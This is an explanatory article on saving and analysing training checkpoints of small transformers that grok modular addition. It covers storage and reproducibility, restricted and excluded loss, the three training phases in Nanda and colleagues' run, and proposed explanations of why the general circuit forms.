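Storage is hardly a reason to save less for a network this small. For one seed, saving every 10 epochs would take about 3.6 GB, and saving every epoch would take about 36 GB. Saving five seeds every 100 epochs takes 1.8 GB.

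Before planning checkpoint storage, it helps to calculate the number of weights from the network's dimensions. *Grokking Modular Addition Transformer*, a public reproduction of the standard run, lists about 2.5 million parameters, but the dimensions it gives imply about 226,000. A storage estimate based on the listed figure would be about eleven times too large.

Checkpoints of large language models are usually saved further apart because they take up so much storage. At 4 bytes per weight, one copy of a model with 12 billion weights takes 48 GB, and 154 copies take about 7.4 TB.

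The weights are enough to run a network and examine everything inside it, but continuing training exactly where it stopped also requires the optimiser state. For AdamW, this consists of two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients (how the loss changes with that weight) and one of their squares. AdamW uses both to set the size of the next step. Saving them triples the size of a checkpoint, to about 2.7 MB for the standard network and 1.1 GB for 400 copies. If a researcher resumes from the weights alone, both averages restart at zero, and the new steps differ from those the original run would have taken.

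Resuming from a checkpoint is useful for experiments that change something partway through training. In one case study, Biderman and colleagues took the weights and optimiser state of several models with 7% of training left, then continued training on the same text with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. Because nothing else changed, they could attribute the resulting drop in measured gender bias to the pronouns.

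A study that only inspects checkpoints doesn't need the optimiser state unless the optimiser is its subject. For the standard network, saving the weights every 100 epochs and the optimiser state every 2,000 is a reasonable compromise. The optimiser states add about 38 MB, and every point in training is then within 2,000 steps of a checkpoint from which training can restart.

### Running it again with finer spacing

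A researcher can also do a first run that records only the loss and accuracy, use them to find the transition, and then train again from the same seed, saving checkpoints frequently around it. This suits networks whose checkpoints take up a lot of storage. It requires a second training run, which for the standard network takes about 21 minutes on one mid-range GPU or three hours on a CPU, according to 575-lab's figures.

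Reusing the seed doesn't guarantee that a second run will repeat the first. 575-lab trained the standard network twice with the same settings, seed and data split. One run ended with four key frequencies and 100% test accuracy, and the other with five key frequencies and 99.84%. 575-lab attributes the difference to rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost to rounding, but 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. A graphics processor adds long lists of numbers in an order that can vary between sessions. The resulting rounding differences are tiny at first, but 40,000 training steps can amplify them into a different solution.

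Before combining checkpoints from the original run and the denser rerun, researchers should compare the two runs' losses at the same epochs. If the loss curves diverge, the dense checkpoints belong to a new run and need their own analysis. Settings that force the processor to add numbers in a fixed order reduce this divergence but usually slow training. Resuming from a checkpoint saved shortly before the transition also helps, because rounding differences then have 2,000 steps to grow instead of 10,000. For a network this small, saving checkpoints densely in the first run is simpler.

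### Events that fall between checkpoints

Some changes start and end between two checkpoints. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) describe a cycle that repeated many times in one run when they trained a network without weight decay on the division task of Power and colleagues. After the network had fitted its training examples, the weights in its last layer grew rapidly. Then the training loss suddenly jumped, the network got some training examples wrong again, and the growth stopped. They saw the cycle with Adam and related optimisers but not with plain gradient descent.

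These episodes may matter for how the network learns. In Thilak and colleagues' runs without weight decay or other regularization, grokking happened almost exclusively at the start of an episode, and networks that had no episodes did not grok. The internal representations also changed quickly during the jumps and very little during the growth between them. Thilak and colleagues warn that the effect is easy to overlook, and widely spaced checkpoints would show that the network had changed but not the instability in between.

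Guerrero (2026), in *Directions That Don't Drift*, saw more extreme collapses in two-layer networks trained on addition modulo 97. Training accuracy repeatedly fell from nearly 100% to about 1%, the level expected from guessing. Guerrero measured accuracy every 100 epochs. In one run, with constraints on its attention weights, training accuracy was down to 32% at epoch 9,000 and had recovered by the next measurement. A collapse that appears in only one measurement could have lasted from 1 to 199 epochs.

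If an event lasts L epochs, starts at a random time and is shorter than the gap N between measurements, the chance of catching it is L/N. Measurements every 100 epochs catch a 20-epoch collapse one time in five, so two observed collapses of that length suggest that about ten occurred.

The final checkpoint can also be misleading in an unstable run. Guerrero trained the same unconstrained network twice from the same seed, and test accuracy ended at 61.1% in one run and 97.3% in the other. Accuracy was still swinging when training stopped, so the final value depended on where epoch 20,000 fell in the swing. Averages over the last 5,000 epochs were closer but still far apart, at 55% and 83%.

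Logging single numbers far more often than weights solves much of this problem. Loss and accuracy on the training and test sets, logged at each of 40,000 epochs, take up 640,000 bytes, less than one checkpoint. The norm of the last layer's weights is a useful fifth number, because Thilak and colleagues saw the cycles most clearly there.

Unlike the training loss, the test loss takes extra time to compute, and the test set has more than twice as many sums as the training set. If a training step takes about three times as long as just computing the answers, a common rule of thumb, then measuring the test loss every epoch makes the run about 80% longer. Measuring it every ten epochs adds only about 8%. Balcells's plotting code implies that the data from Nanda and colleagues' main run contain the training loss for every epoch and the test loss for every tenth.

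Frequent logs can show that the training loss jumped, but not what happened inside the network. To capture that, the training program can keep the most recent 20 or so copies of the network in memory and write them to disk whenever the loss jumps. For the standard network, these copies take about 18 MB.

### What to record with the weights

A checkpoint is much less useful if nobody can tell which run it came from or which sums the network had seen. These items take almost no space:

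- The untrained network at step 0. Barak and colleagues' measure of how far the weights have moved needs this starting point. It is also a baseline for other tests. In *Detection Without Suppression*, a simple classifier could read from the network's internal activity whether a name was repeated, with 99% accuracy during the drop. The same test gave about 89% on the untrained network, so training accounts for much less of the result than the 99% suggests.
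- The seeds. The starting weights and the data split often have separate ones, as in *Grokking Modular Addition Transformer*, which used 999 and 598. Nanda recommends saving checkpoints from several seeds as an easy check on the results.
- The list of training sums, and not just the seed that generated it, because a new software version may turn the same seed into a different split. With the wrong 30% marked as training data, about 30% of the supposed test sums would be ones the network had trained on. A network that had only memorised would then seem to get almost a third of unseen sums right.
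- The order of the data. It hardly matters when every step uses the whole training set. With small batches, it determines what the network had seen by a given checkpoint. Biderman and colleagues released a tool that reconstructs the exact batch at each step, and they used the known order to test whether models memorise passages better at some points in training than at others. They found that the position made no difference.
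- The learning-rate schedule, including its planned length. Many schedules lower the learning rate gradually to reach a minimum at the last step. A rerun that stops at step 10,000 of 143,000 should still have nearly the full rate there. If the program is told that training lasts 10,000 steps, the rate will already have fallen to its minimum.
- The optimiser's other constants. When Guerrero shortened the memory of AdamW's average of squared gradients (from 0.999 to 0.98 in its usual notation) and added a ten-step warm-up, the median epoch of grokking fell from 4,985 to 2,230. Thilak and colleagues changed only a small constant that keeps AdamW from dividing by zero, and at its largest value the network had not generalised after 500,000 steps.
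- The versions of the software, the type of processor and the epoch of each copy. Copy number 40 in the 575-lab files comes from epoch 4,100, because numbering starts at 0 and the first copy is from epoch 100. In a series that begins with the untrained network, it would come from epoch 4,000.

Numerical precision should be recorded separately, because it affects both training and measurement. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) describes a failure that can occur after a network has fitted its training data, when it keeps lowering its loss by making all its scores larger without changing any answer. Eventually the right answer's score exceeds the others by so much that its probability rounds to exactly 1, the loss becomes zero, and learning stops. In the paper's experiments, this failure prevented grokking, and networks that avoided it grokked even without regularisation.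 Two runs that differ only in precision may therefore end differently, so anyone investigating why a network never generalised needs to know which precision it used.

The gap between 32-bit numbers just above 1 is about 10⁻⁷, and the final loss of Nanda and colleagues' main network is barely larger, at 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. If the loss were computed in 32 bits, it would come out as exactly zero on many individual sums, and small differences between late checkpoints would be partly rounding error. After training, researchers can still avoid this by converting the saved network's scores to 64-bit numbers before computing the loss, but they can't change the precision of the training itself.

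## How is the same analysis run at every checkpoint, and what did it find?

To test whether the finished network depended on its key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues removed them from its output and measured how much its performance dropped. They then ran the same kind of test on earlier checkpoints from the same run, measuring how well the network added with only the key frequencies in its output and how well it added without them. The curves show a circuit growing over thousands of epochs in which test accuracy barely changed.

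### The procedure

1. Find the key frequencies in the final network. Nanda and colleagues apply a Fourier transform to the table of weights that leads from the 512 neurons to the 113 scores, and take the frequencies whose amplitudes stand out. In their main run these are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and the list stays the same for every checkpoint.
2. Load the weights of one checkpoint into a network of the same design.
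3. Run the network on all 12,769 pairs and record the 113 scores at the equals sign for each pair.
4. Take the scores for one candidate answer and arrange them in a square grid, with a down one side and b along the other. Apply the two-dimensional Fourier transform, which rewrites the grid as 12,769 amplitudes. Do the same for the other 112 candidates.
5. Set some of the amplitudes to zero, either keeping only the key-frequency terms and the constant, or removing only the key-frequency terms.
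6. Transform the amplitudes back into scores.
7. Convert the scores into probabilities and compute the loss.
8. Repeat steps 2 to 7 for every other checkpoint, and plot the results against the epoch, next to the ordinary training and test loss.

Running the analysis at every checkpoint takes little computing. For 400 checkpoints, the network is run on about 5.1 million sums, compared with about 153 million during training (3,830 sums, 40,000 times each). Skipping step 5 is a simple way to check the code, since the loss should then come out unchanged.

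For step 1, Balcells looks for the key frequencies in the neurons' activity instead of the weights, by averaging the squared amplitudes over all 512 neurons. Both methods can fairly be criticized for relying on hindsight. Nanda and colleagues also tried a version that needs no list of key frequencies. They removed each of the 56 frequencies in turn, took the highest resulting loss, and report broadly similar curves.

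### Restricted loss and excluded loss

Step 5 acts on four terms for each key frequency:

cos(wa) cos(wb), sin(wa) sin(wb), sin(wa) cos(wb), cos(wa) sin(wb)

These are the products from which the network builds cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). Five key frequencies give 20 terms out of 12,769, so the scores at any checkpoint split exactly into three parts:

scores = constant + key terms + everything else

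The constant is each candidate's average score over all pairs. The two losses each leave out one of the other parts:

restricted loss = −ln(probability of the right answer, using constant + key terms), averaged over all 12,769 pairs

excluded loss = −ln(probability of the right answer, using constant + everything else), averaged over the training pairs

Restricted loss measures how well the wave circuit would add if nothing else contributed to the output. The filter can let through terms that don't compute addition, because the same four products can also form waves in a − b. But the loss falls only if the remaining terms favour the right answers.

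Excluded loss measures how well the network does on its training sums without the wave circuit. It relies on the assumption that memorisation doesn't favour particular frequencies. If memorisation contributed equally to all 12,769 terms, the 20 key terms would hold under 0.2% of its contribution, and removing them would barely affect it. The wave circuit's useful output is all in those 20 terms, so removing them would disable it.

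The excluded loss covers only training sums because both methods get those right. A network that had only memorised would fail on unseen sums with or without the key frequencies, so removing those frequencies there would show little.

### Sparsity and total weight

Nanda and colleagues tracked two further quantities, which come from the weights and not from the output. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, measures how far a few frequencies dominate a table of weights. A Fourier transform of the embedding gives a size for each wave, and for n sizes x₁ to xₙ with average x̄,

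G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n² x̄)

G is 0 if all the sizes are equal. If five of 56 frequencies had the same size and the rest were zero, G would be 1 − 5/56, or about 0.91. Nanda and colleagues computed G for the embedding and for the weights from the neurons to the scores.

The other quantity is the sum of the network's squared weights, Σ θᵢ², which measures how much total weight a solution uses.

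The table gives what one would expect to see in two extreme cases (4.73 is the loss of an even guess).

| Measure | Network that only memorised | Network that only uses the wave circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | near 0 | near 0 |
| Test loss | above 4.73 | near 0 |
| Restricted loss | about 4.73 or higher | near 0 |
| Excluded loss | near 0 | about 4.73 or higher |
| Gini coefficient | low | high |
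| Sum of squared weights | larger | smaller, at the same training loss |

Training loss cannot distinguish memorisation from a general solution. Test loss can, but when a network mixes the two, test loss stays high as long as memorisation interferes with the answers to unseen sums. Restricted and excluded loss are useful for these mixtures because they measure the two contributions separately.

### The three phases of the main run

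Nanda and colleagues found that the curves divide the main run into three phases, followed by a long stable period.

| Measure | Memorisation (epochs 0 to 1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400) | Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | falls quickly | flat | low, settling slightly lower |
| Test loss | high | high and flat | falls suddenly |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
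| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
| Gini coefficient | nearly flat | rises slowly | rises sharply |
| Sum of squared weights | rises | falls smoothly | falls sharply |

In the first phase, excluded loss falls along with training loss, so the network is learning its training sums without relying on the frequencies it will later depend on. Balcells reports that training loss drops below one millionth after just over 1,000 epochs, while test loss stays the same or gets slightly worse.

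Training and test loss barely change during the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation, but excluded loss rises throughout. Removing the 20 key terms does little harm at epoch 1,400 and a great deal by epoch 9,400, so the network relies increasingly on the wave circuit, in place of its earlier method, to keep getting its training sums right. The total weight shrinks over the same period, and Nanda and colleagues infer that weight decay probably drives the change.

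The study's central result is that the network builds a circuit that can add before test accuracy jumps, which happens later, during cleanup. In Balcells's plot, test loss starts to drop sharply shortly before epoch 10,000 and falls below one millionth at about epoch 14,000. The most abrupt change at this point is the removal of the memorised solution. The sum of squared weights drops sharply, and the Gini coefficient climbs as the weights outside the key frequencies fade.

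Other curves in the paper's appendix fit this account. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies in the output, accuracy rose earlier than it did for the intact network. They also fitted the five waves cos(w(a + b − c)) to the scores at each checkpoint and found that each wave gradually grew stronger.

The gradual growth also counts against the idea that grokking is a random search. Beren Millidge suggested in 2022 that a network wanders among equally good solutions until it finds one that generalises. If that were the case, we would not expect thousands of epochs of steady progress towards the same five frequencies beforehand. Barak and colleagues had already argued against random search for sparse parity.

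Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also tested how much the training loss has to fall during the jump. In their main runs, it fell by only 1.5% to 3.4% while accuracy on unseen sums rose from 10% to 90%. They then tested whether accuracy could rise that much with no fall in training loss. They fixed the rules in advance, trained 20 new networks on addition modulo 23, and required at least 18 to pass, but only 10 did. Up to 50% accuracy, though, the training loss stayed within 0.001% of the highest value it had reached, so the first half of the rise can happen without any visible improvement on the training sums.

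### How noise can hide a working circuit

A network can contain a circuit for addition and still get nearly every unseen sum wrong, because the right answer has to score higher than all 112 wrong answers. The numbers below illustrate this and do not come from a trained network.

Suppose the wave circuit gives the right answer a score of 8 and every wrong answer a score of 0. Alone, it would answer every sum correctly, with a loss of about 0.04. Suppose also that the memorised solution raises the right answer's score on training sums, but on an unseen sum adds a random number to each of the 113 scores, drawn independently from a bell curve centred on zero. The highest of the 112 numbers added to wrong answers is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above zero.

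| Standard deviation of the noise | Average of the highest wrong score | Accuracy on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20.4 | 8% |
| 4 | 10.2 | 31% |
| 2 | 5.1 | 91% |
| 1 | 2.5 | nearly 100% |

In the top row, the right answer would score higher than any given wrong answer 76% of the time, but higher than all of them only 8% of the time. The circuit is the same in every row, yet reducing the noise to a quarter raises accuracy from 8% to 91%. Restricted loss would be about 0.04 in every row, because the filter removes almost all of the noise.

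A stronger circuit has the same effect as less noise. If the noise stayed at 8 and the right answer's score grew from 8 to 32, accuracy would also reach 91%. In a real network, the circuit also gives some wrong answers high scores, and the errors from memorisation may not be independent. But the curve still has a steep part, so accuracy can change very little with the first improvements and then a lot with later ones of the same size.

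### How complete was the circuit before the jump?

Restricted loss keeps falling during cleanup, and its curve bends at about the time test loss starts to drop. The circuit was therefore already affecting the output thousands of epochs earlier, but it was still getting stronger while accuracy rose. This supports a slightly weaker claim than the one Nanda and colleagues make, which is that the circuit forms "well before" grokking and is complete when cleanup begins. Cleanup and the circuit's growth overlap, and the phase boundaries don't show how much each contributed to the rise in accuracy.

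575-lab's separate run of the standard network supports the same conclusion. At epoch 1,000, its four final frequencies accounted for about 12% of the variance in the embedding, compared with 7% if all 56 frequencies had been equal. They accounted for 54% when test accuracy passed 90%, and 92% at the end. One of the four had formed a clean circle by epoch 4,100, long before the other three. These figures describe only the embedding, so we can't tell from them when the rest of the circuit was ready.

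The boundaries follow bends in the curves, so another reader might reasonably place them a few hundred epochs earlier or later. A fixed numerical rule makes the dates reproducible, but they can still be wrong. In *Where Grokking Happens* (2026), a network counted as having memorised if its training accuracy was at least 99% and its accuracy on out-of-distribution examples was at most 35%. The program that looked for the last such checkpoint before generalisation checked only the second condition. Late in training, some networks went through a brief instability of the kind Thilak and colleagues described, which lowered both accuracies, and the program labelled these checkpoints as memorised. This happened in 8 of 12 runs, and correcting it moved the date by a median of 550 steps.

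### The same measurements on four more seeds

Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on four networks with the same design but different seeds to check that the main run was not a fluke. The last two columns show the loss after removing parts of the final network's output.

| Seed | Key frequencies | Test loss | Key frequencies removed | Only key frequencies kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 | 2.07 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
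| 2 | 40, 44, 53 | 2.10 × 10⁻⁷ | 11 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 | 2.05 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.7 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 | 2.33 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.8 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

Only a few frequencies appear in more than one set, so researchers have to repeat step 1 for every run. If they reused the main run's list for another seed, they would mostly be tracking the wrong waves.

As in the main run, removing the key frequencies makes every network perform worse than uniform guessing, and keeping only those frequencies gives better performance than the intact network.

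The curves had much the same shapes as in the main run, and Nanda and colleagues could divide each run into the same three phases. Restricted loss again started to fall before the jump. Only the end of memorisation, at about epoch 1,400, came at the same time in every run. The order of events thus repeated, but the figures of 9,400 and 14,000 apply to only one run. Averaging the curves over seeds would therefore be a mistake, because five sudden drops at different epochs average out to a gradual slope.

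### More data, less data and other primes

Nanda and colleagues also varied the share of the addition table that the network trained on. With 10% or 20% of the table, the network had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. With 30% to 50% it grokked, and it did so sooner when it had more data. From 60% upward it generalised immediately.

The networks trained on 40% to 90% of the table still ended up with the wave algorithm, using between two and five key frequencies. For five of these six networks, a weighted sum of waves cos(w(a + b − c)) explained 91% to 99% of the variance in the scores. The network trained on 80% had only two key frequencies, and the formula explained 64% of the variance. Its test accuracy was still above 99.95%, so a network can evidently add well even when the formula describes only part of what it computes.

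Changing the prime had less predictable effects. The numbers of training sums in the table are calculated from the shares.

| Prime | Share in training | Training sums | Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 30% | about 840 | 1 | never generalised |
| 53 | 30% | about 840 | 5 | grokked |
| 109 | 30% | about 3,560 | 1 | grokked, like the main run |
| 401 | 5% or 10% | about 8,000 or 16,000 | 1 | memorised, never generalised |
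| 401 | 20% | about 32,000 | 1 | generalised immediately |
| 401 | 30% | about 48,000 | 0.3 to 8 | generalised immediately |

Nanda and colleagues suggest that memorising about 840 sums takes such small weights that ordinary weight decay does not favour the general solution. More data also helps at this size. 575-lab trained a network on half the addition table modulo 53 with a weight decay of 1, and it passed 90% test accuracy at epoch 1,637.

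For the prime 401, they suggest that the much larger number of training sums favours the general solution from the start. That can't be the whole explanation, because 8,000 sums were too few at 401 when 3,830 had been enough at 113. The share of the table used for training doesn't explain it either, since 20% was enough at 401 and too little at 113. Grokking seems to need a balance between the two solutions, and at 401 none of the settings they tried produced it.

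Three other tasks, including the addition of five-digit numbers, showed a similar dependence on limited data. The addition network's training and test loss fell together when it saw new random sums at every step, but it grokked when it had only 700 sums to train on. The loss dropped abruptly in both cases, and with unlimited data each digit of the answer had its own drop. An ability can therefore appear suddenly without test performance lagging behind training performance, and limiting the data adds that lag.

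### Other designs and other forms of regularisation

Two-layer transformers also grokked to some degree, but their training loss spiked repeatedly, which makes their curves harder to read. For one seed, Nanda and colleagues plotted the excluded loss and found that it changed fairly smoothly before the jump, as in the one-layer network. The five two-layer networks ended with three to five key frequencies each. Their final test losses ranged from about 10⁻⁶ to 0.065, so some learned the task much less cleanly than the one-layer networks.

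The runs without weight decay never grokked, and in the one that Nanda and colleagues plotted, excluded loss did not rise. This suggests that excluded loss does not rise just because a network trains for a long time, so its rise in the main run is better evidence that a circuit was forming.

The paper says that weaker weight decay delays grokking, but the times it lists show the opposite: about 3,000 epochs at a weight decay of 0.3, 5,000 to 10,000 at 1, and 20,000 at 3. The caption of the corresponding plot agrees that weaker decay delays grokking, so the first and last times are probably swapped.

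Nanda and colleagues also replaced weight decay with two other kinds of regularisation. None of the networks trained with ℓ₁ regularisation, which penalises the absolute size of the weights, grokked. With dropout, which switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step, all three seeds grokked at rates of 20% and 50%.

A low Gini coefficient is weak evidence that a network has failed to generalise, at least when something other than weight decay restrains it. At the end of training, the dropout networks' embeddings had Gini coefficients of only 0.19 to 0.26, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for the one-layer networks trained with weight decay on 40% to 90% of the table. From the embeddings alone, the dropout networks would seem to have hardly begun organising themselves by frequency, yet they answered at least 99.6% of unseen sums correctly. Their scores also still followed the wave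 formula fairly well, with five to nine key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues suspect that these networks needed more training and that dropout forces a network to keep spare copies of its computation.

### A task that needs two circuits

*Assign and Add* (2026) extends the approach to a transformer that has to look up the values of variables before adding them. Its progress measures include accuracy on test sets that each isolate one part of the task. By step 5,000, the network had learned modular addition but was only beginning to learn to look up variables.

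Accuracy then jumped on most of the test sets between steps 5,300 and 5,400, just as the attention circuit that fetches the variables' values appeared. A second jump, between steps 14,500 and 16,000, affected only sums with a particular variable in the second position, an arrangement absent from the training data. Until then the network had failed to fetch the right value for those sums. The addition circuit here could not work until another circuit supplied its inputs, whereas in Nanda and colleagues' main run memorisation masked a circuit that could already add.

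## What is happening in the weights before test accuracy rises?

In Nanda and colleagues' main run, the wave circuit grew for about 8,000 epochs while training and test loss barely moved. Their curves don't explain why it grew. The network already got every training sum right by epoch 1,400, so something other than correcting mistakes must have kept pushing its weights towards a method that also works on unseen sums. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which differ in what a checkpoint from this period should contain.

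### A cheaper circuit takes over

Nanda and colleagues suggest that the wave circuit replaces memorisation because it can fit the same training sums with smaller weights. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency*, developed this idea into a theory. They call a circuit efficient if it gives the right answers high scores with little total weight. With weight decay, training in effect minimises

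training loss + λ × (sum of squared weights)

where λ is the strength of the decay. If two circuits give the training sums equally good scores, shifting strength from the less efficient one to the more efficient one leaves the first term alone and lowers the second. The training loss can therefore stay flat while the network changes a great deal. The theory also needs the general circuit to be slower to learn, since otherwise there would be no delay.

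Memorising takes more weight for every extra training sum, while the wave circuit uses the same waves for all of them. Below some critical number of training sums, memorising should therefore take less weight than the wave circuit. Varma and colleagues tested this by further training networks that had already grokked, but on less data. When the data fell below the critical size, test accuracy dropped again, which they call ungrokking. These networks already had the wave circuit and lost it, so a failure to find it can't explain their poor test accuracy.

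This theory predicts that later checkpoints will depend more on the wave circuit and have less total weight, and both happened in the main run. It may also explain why 8,000 training sums were too few for the prime 401 when 3,830 were enough for 113. The embedding has to store waves for 401 numbers instead of 113, so the general circuit needs more weight too.

Nanda and colleagues' results with other forms of regularisation fit the efficiency explanation less well. ℓ₁ regularisation also favours small weights but never led to grokking, while dropout, which doesn't shrink weights directly, did. If efficiency is the reason for grokking, it must depend on how training penalises weights, or on something other than their size.

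### Sliding towards smaller weights

Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, makes a more precise claim about the path the weights take after memorisation. His simplest case is a two-weight model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has to learn addition from a single example, 1 + 1 = 2. Any two weights that sum to 2 fit the example, but only (1, 1) adds correctly in general.

The weights start at (−1, 1) and reach roughly (0, 2) in about ten steps, where the training loss is close to zero. Over the next few hundred steps, weight decay moves them along the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 to (1, 1). This reduces the sum of squared weights from about 4 to 2, the lowest value on that line. At (1, 1), the model can add numbers that were not in its training data.

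In a large network, the weight settings with zero training loss form a curved surface instead of a line. Musat proves that, close to this surface, the gradient of the loss is almost perpendicular to it, so the loss keeps the network near the surface but hardly moves the network along it. Weight decay moves the network along the surface, in whichever direction reduces the sum of squared weights fastest. Musat notes that Boursier and colleagues reached a very similar result at about the same time.

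The weights should move along the surface at a speed proportional to the weight decay λ, so halving λ should double the time to grok. If Nanda and colleagues did swap the first and last of their grokking times, their networks took about 20,000 epochs to grok at a decay of 0.3, 5,000 to 10,000 at 1, and 3,000 at 3. Multiplying each decay by its time gives 6,000, 5,000 to 10,000, and 9,000, which are roughly constant, as the theory predicts.

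Musat also compared the actual updates of small networks learning modular addition with the direction his theory predicts. The match was closest during the jump in test performance, although the theory should cover the whole period after memorisation.

He then simulated the theory directly for addition modulo 37. At every step, the program refitted the last layer to match the training sums exactly and used his formula to update only the first layer. Training loss was zero throughout, yet test accuracy stayed at chance for about 500 steps and reached 100% after about 2,000. The first layer developed circles of equal size along the way. In this simulation, at least, the delay did not depend on training loss falling further.

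The proof assumes squared error, a smooth network and vanishingly small weight decay, but the standard setup uses cross-entropy. Cross-entropy never reaches exactly zero, so a network can always lower it by making its scores larger. In He and colleagues' network, total weight was still growing when test loss fell sharply, so norm minimisation can't be the whole explanation there.

### Frequencies compete inside each neuron

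Neither efficiency nor norm minimisation explains where the waves come from. He et al. trace them to the random starting weights. Each neuron's starting weights are a mixture of all the frequencies, but by the end of training only one frequency remains in each neuron.

For one frequency in one neuron, let α be the strength of its wave in the input weights and β its strength in the output weights. The two waves also have phases, φ and ψ. In a finished neuron the output phase is twice the input phase, so the misalignment is D = 2φ − ψ. Early in training, the three quantities change at approximately these rates:

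rate of change of α = 2P × α × β × cos D

rate of change of β = P × α² × cos D

rate of change of D = −P × (4β + α²/β) × sin D

The paper has a minus sign inside the last bracket, but its separate equations for the two phases give a plus. Both strengths grow when the phases are nearly aligned, because cos D is then close to 1. If the phases are more than a quarter turn apart, cos D is negative and both strengths shrink until the phases come within a quarter turn of each other. No other frequency appears in the equations, so all the frequencies in a neuron grow at the same time without affecting one another.

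One frequency comes to dominate because a wave grows proportionally faster as it gets stronger. If two frequencies are perfectly aligned and α is √2 times β for both, β grows at a rate proportional to β². If one starts with β = 1.1 and the other with β = 1, the first reaches 110 when the second has only reached 10, so a 10% lead has become an elevenfold one. With exponential growth, the lead would have stayed at 10%.

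Misalignment matters just as much. He et al. prove that if all the frequencies in a neuron start with equal strength, the one with the best-aligned phases very probably ends up strongest. Their equations also show that the phases align early. If the input and output waves start equally strong, sin D falls to a fourteenth of its starting value by the time β doubles. Checkpoints should therefore show aligned phases well before the waves are large, and it should be possible to predict the strongest frequency from the untrained network. In their experiments, the frequencies that ended up strongest had started with larger waves and better alignment.

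The proofs assume squaring neurons, small starting weights and training on the whole table, so they don't cover grokking. To study grokking, He and colleagues trained a ReLU network on 75% of the table modulo 23 with a weight decay of 2. By the end of memorisation, at about step 2,200, a leading frequency was already emerging in individual neurons, along with noise at other frequencies. Over the following steps, the leading frequencies kept growing while weight decay removed the others, and test loss fell. Total weight began to fall only after about step 10,000, when test accuracy was already close to 100% and improving very slowly.

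Test accuracy in this run had reached about 70% by the end of memorisation, but this did not show that the network had learned addition in general. The network treats its two inputs identically, so memorising 3 + 5 also gives it the answer to 5 + 3. With 75% of the table in the training set, most test sums appear there with their inputs swapped. The network failed completely on the test sums that do not.

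The competition explains why each neuron settles on one frequency, but not why the standard transformer ends with three to five frequencies overall. If the competition in each neuron were independent, each of the 56 frequencies should win in at least one neuron, as all 11 did modulo 23.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* explains why the competition is between waves. If a is 3, the right answer is always b shifted by 3, and a shift doesn't mix frequencies. The first gradients depend on how often each answer occurs with each input, so they act on each frequency separately. This derivation starts from the training data, whereas He and colleagues assume that waves are the right way to describe the weights.

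In this account, weight decay filters out frequencies that would take too long to grow. Without decay, a frequency starts growing rapidly after a time that depends on its starting weights. With decay, this happens only if that time is shorter than a limit proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the decay strength. In the experiments, most neurons shrank towards zero, and the few that grew were dominated by one frequency. The training data included some wrong answers, but the correct examples drove most of this growth.

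The same statistics explain why, early in training, the loss falls faster on examples with random answers than on those with correct answers, even though the random ones follow no rule. In the full addition table, every answer occurs exactly once for each value of a, so knowing a alone doesn't help predict the answer. Random answers repeat by chance, so some are more common than others for a given a, and the network can learn these frequencies before it learns to combine the inputs.

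### How much of the solution exists when memorisation ends?

Swaroop (2026) argues in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already in the weights when the network has memorised its training sums. He trained networks with 256 ReLU neurons and no attention on 30% of the addition table modulo 97. In some runs, he replaced between 5% and 30% of the training answers with random wrong ones. Final accuracy on unseen sums fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose, from 93% at the lowest share to 0.4% at the highest.

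The input weights of most neurons looked more like square waves than smooth ones, with most values near a fixed high or low level. In a perfect square wave, the component at three times the main frequency is a third as large as the main component. Swaroop's ratio is at most about 0.22, so the weights only approximate this shape.

With square waves, one half of the numbers on a neuron's circle pushes it up and the other half pushes it down, separately for a and for b. The neuron fires only when both inputs are in their upward halves. Its output weights then favour answers near the sum of the centres of those halves, so the output phase has to equal the phase for a plus the phase for b. In He and colleagues' networks, a and b share the same weights, so this sum is the doubled phase again.

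Swaroop used this structure to build a new network from each checkpoint:

1. Find the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights for a.
2. Read off the phase of the strongest wave in its weights for a, its weights for b and its output weights.
3. Replace the input weights with perfect square waves and the output weights with a perfect cosine, using that frequency and those phases. Give every wave the same height and set all biases (the constants added to neurons) to zero.
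4. Test the new network on the unseen sums without training it.

| Wrong answers in training | Checkpoint | Accuracy of the trained network | Accuracy of the rebuilt network |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | training accuracy first reaches 99% | 0.00% | 85.2% |
| 30% | training accuracy first reaches 99% | 0.10% | 67.6% |
| none | end of training | 99.98% | 99.9% |
| 30% | end of training | 0.40% | 95.8% |

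The study's headline result, in the last row, is 95.8% accuracy from networks that score 0.40%. Those networks were fully trained and had seen many wrong answers, so the result shows that the structure survives noise. The evidence that structure comes before grokking is the 85.2% in the first row.

The rebuilding procedure can't supply the whole algorithm, because networks rebuilt from random weights scored about 1 in 97, which is chance, so the relation between the three phases must come from training. Swaroop built networks from scratch with perfectly related phases, and these scored 80% with 128 neurons and 94% with 192. By that standard, a clean network at the end of memorisation holds about as much phase information as 150 of these neurons.

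The procedure still helps considerably in other ways, though. It discards everything in a neuron except one wave, which removes most of what the network had memorised, and it makes all the neurons equally strong. When Swaroop kept the heights and biases the networks had learned, the rebuilt versions scored only 37% to 63% at the end of memorisation. The checkpoint contains much of the information needed to add, but the network uses almost none of it on unseen sums.

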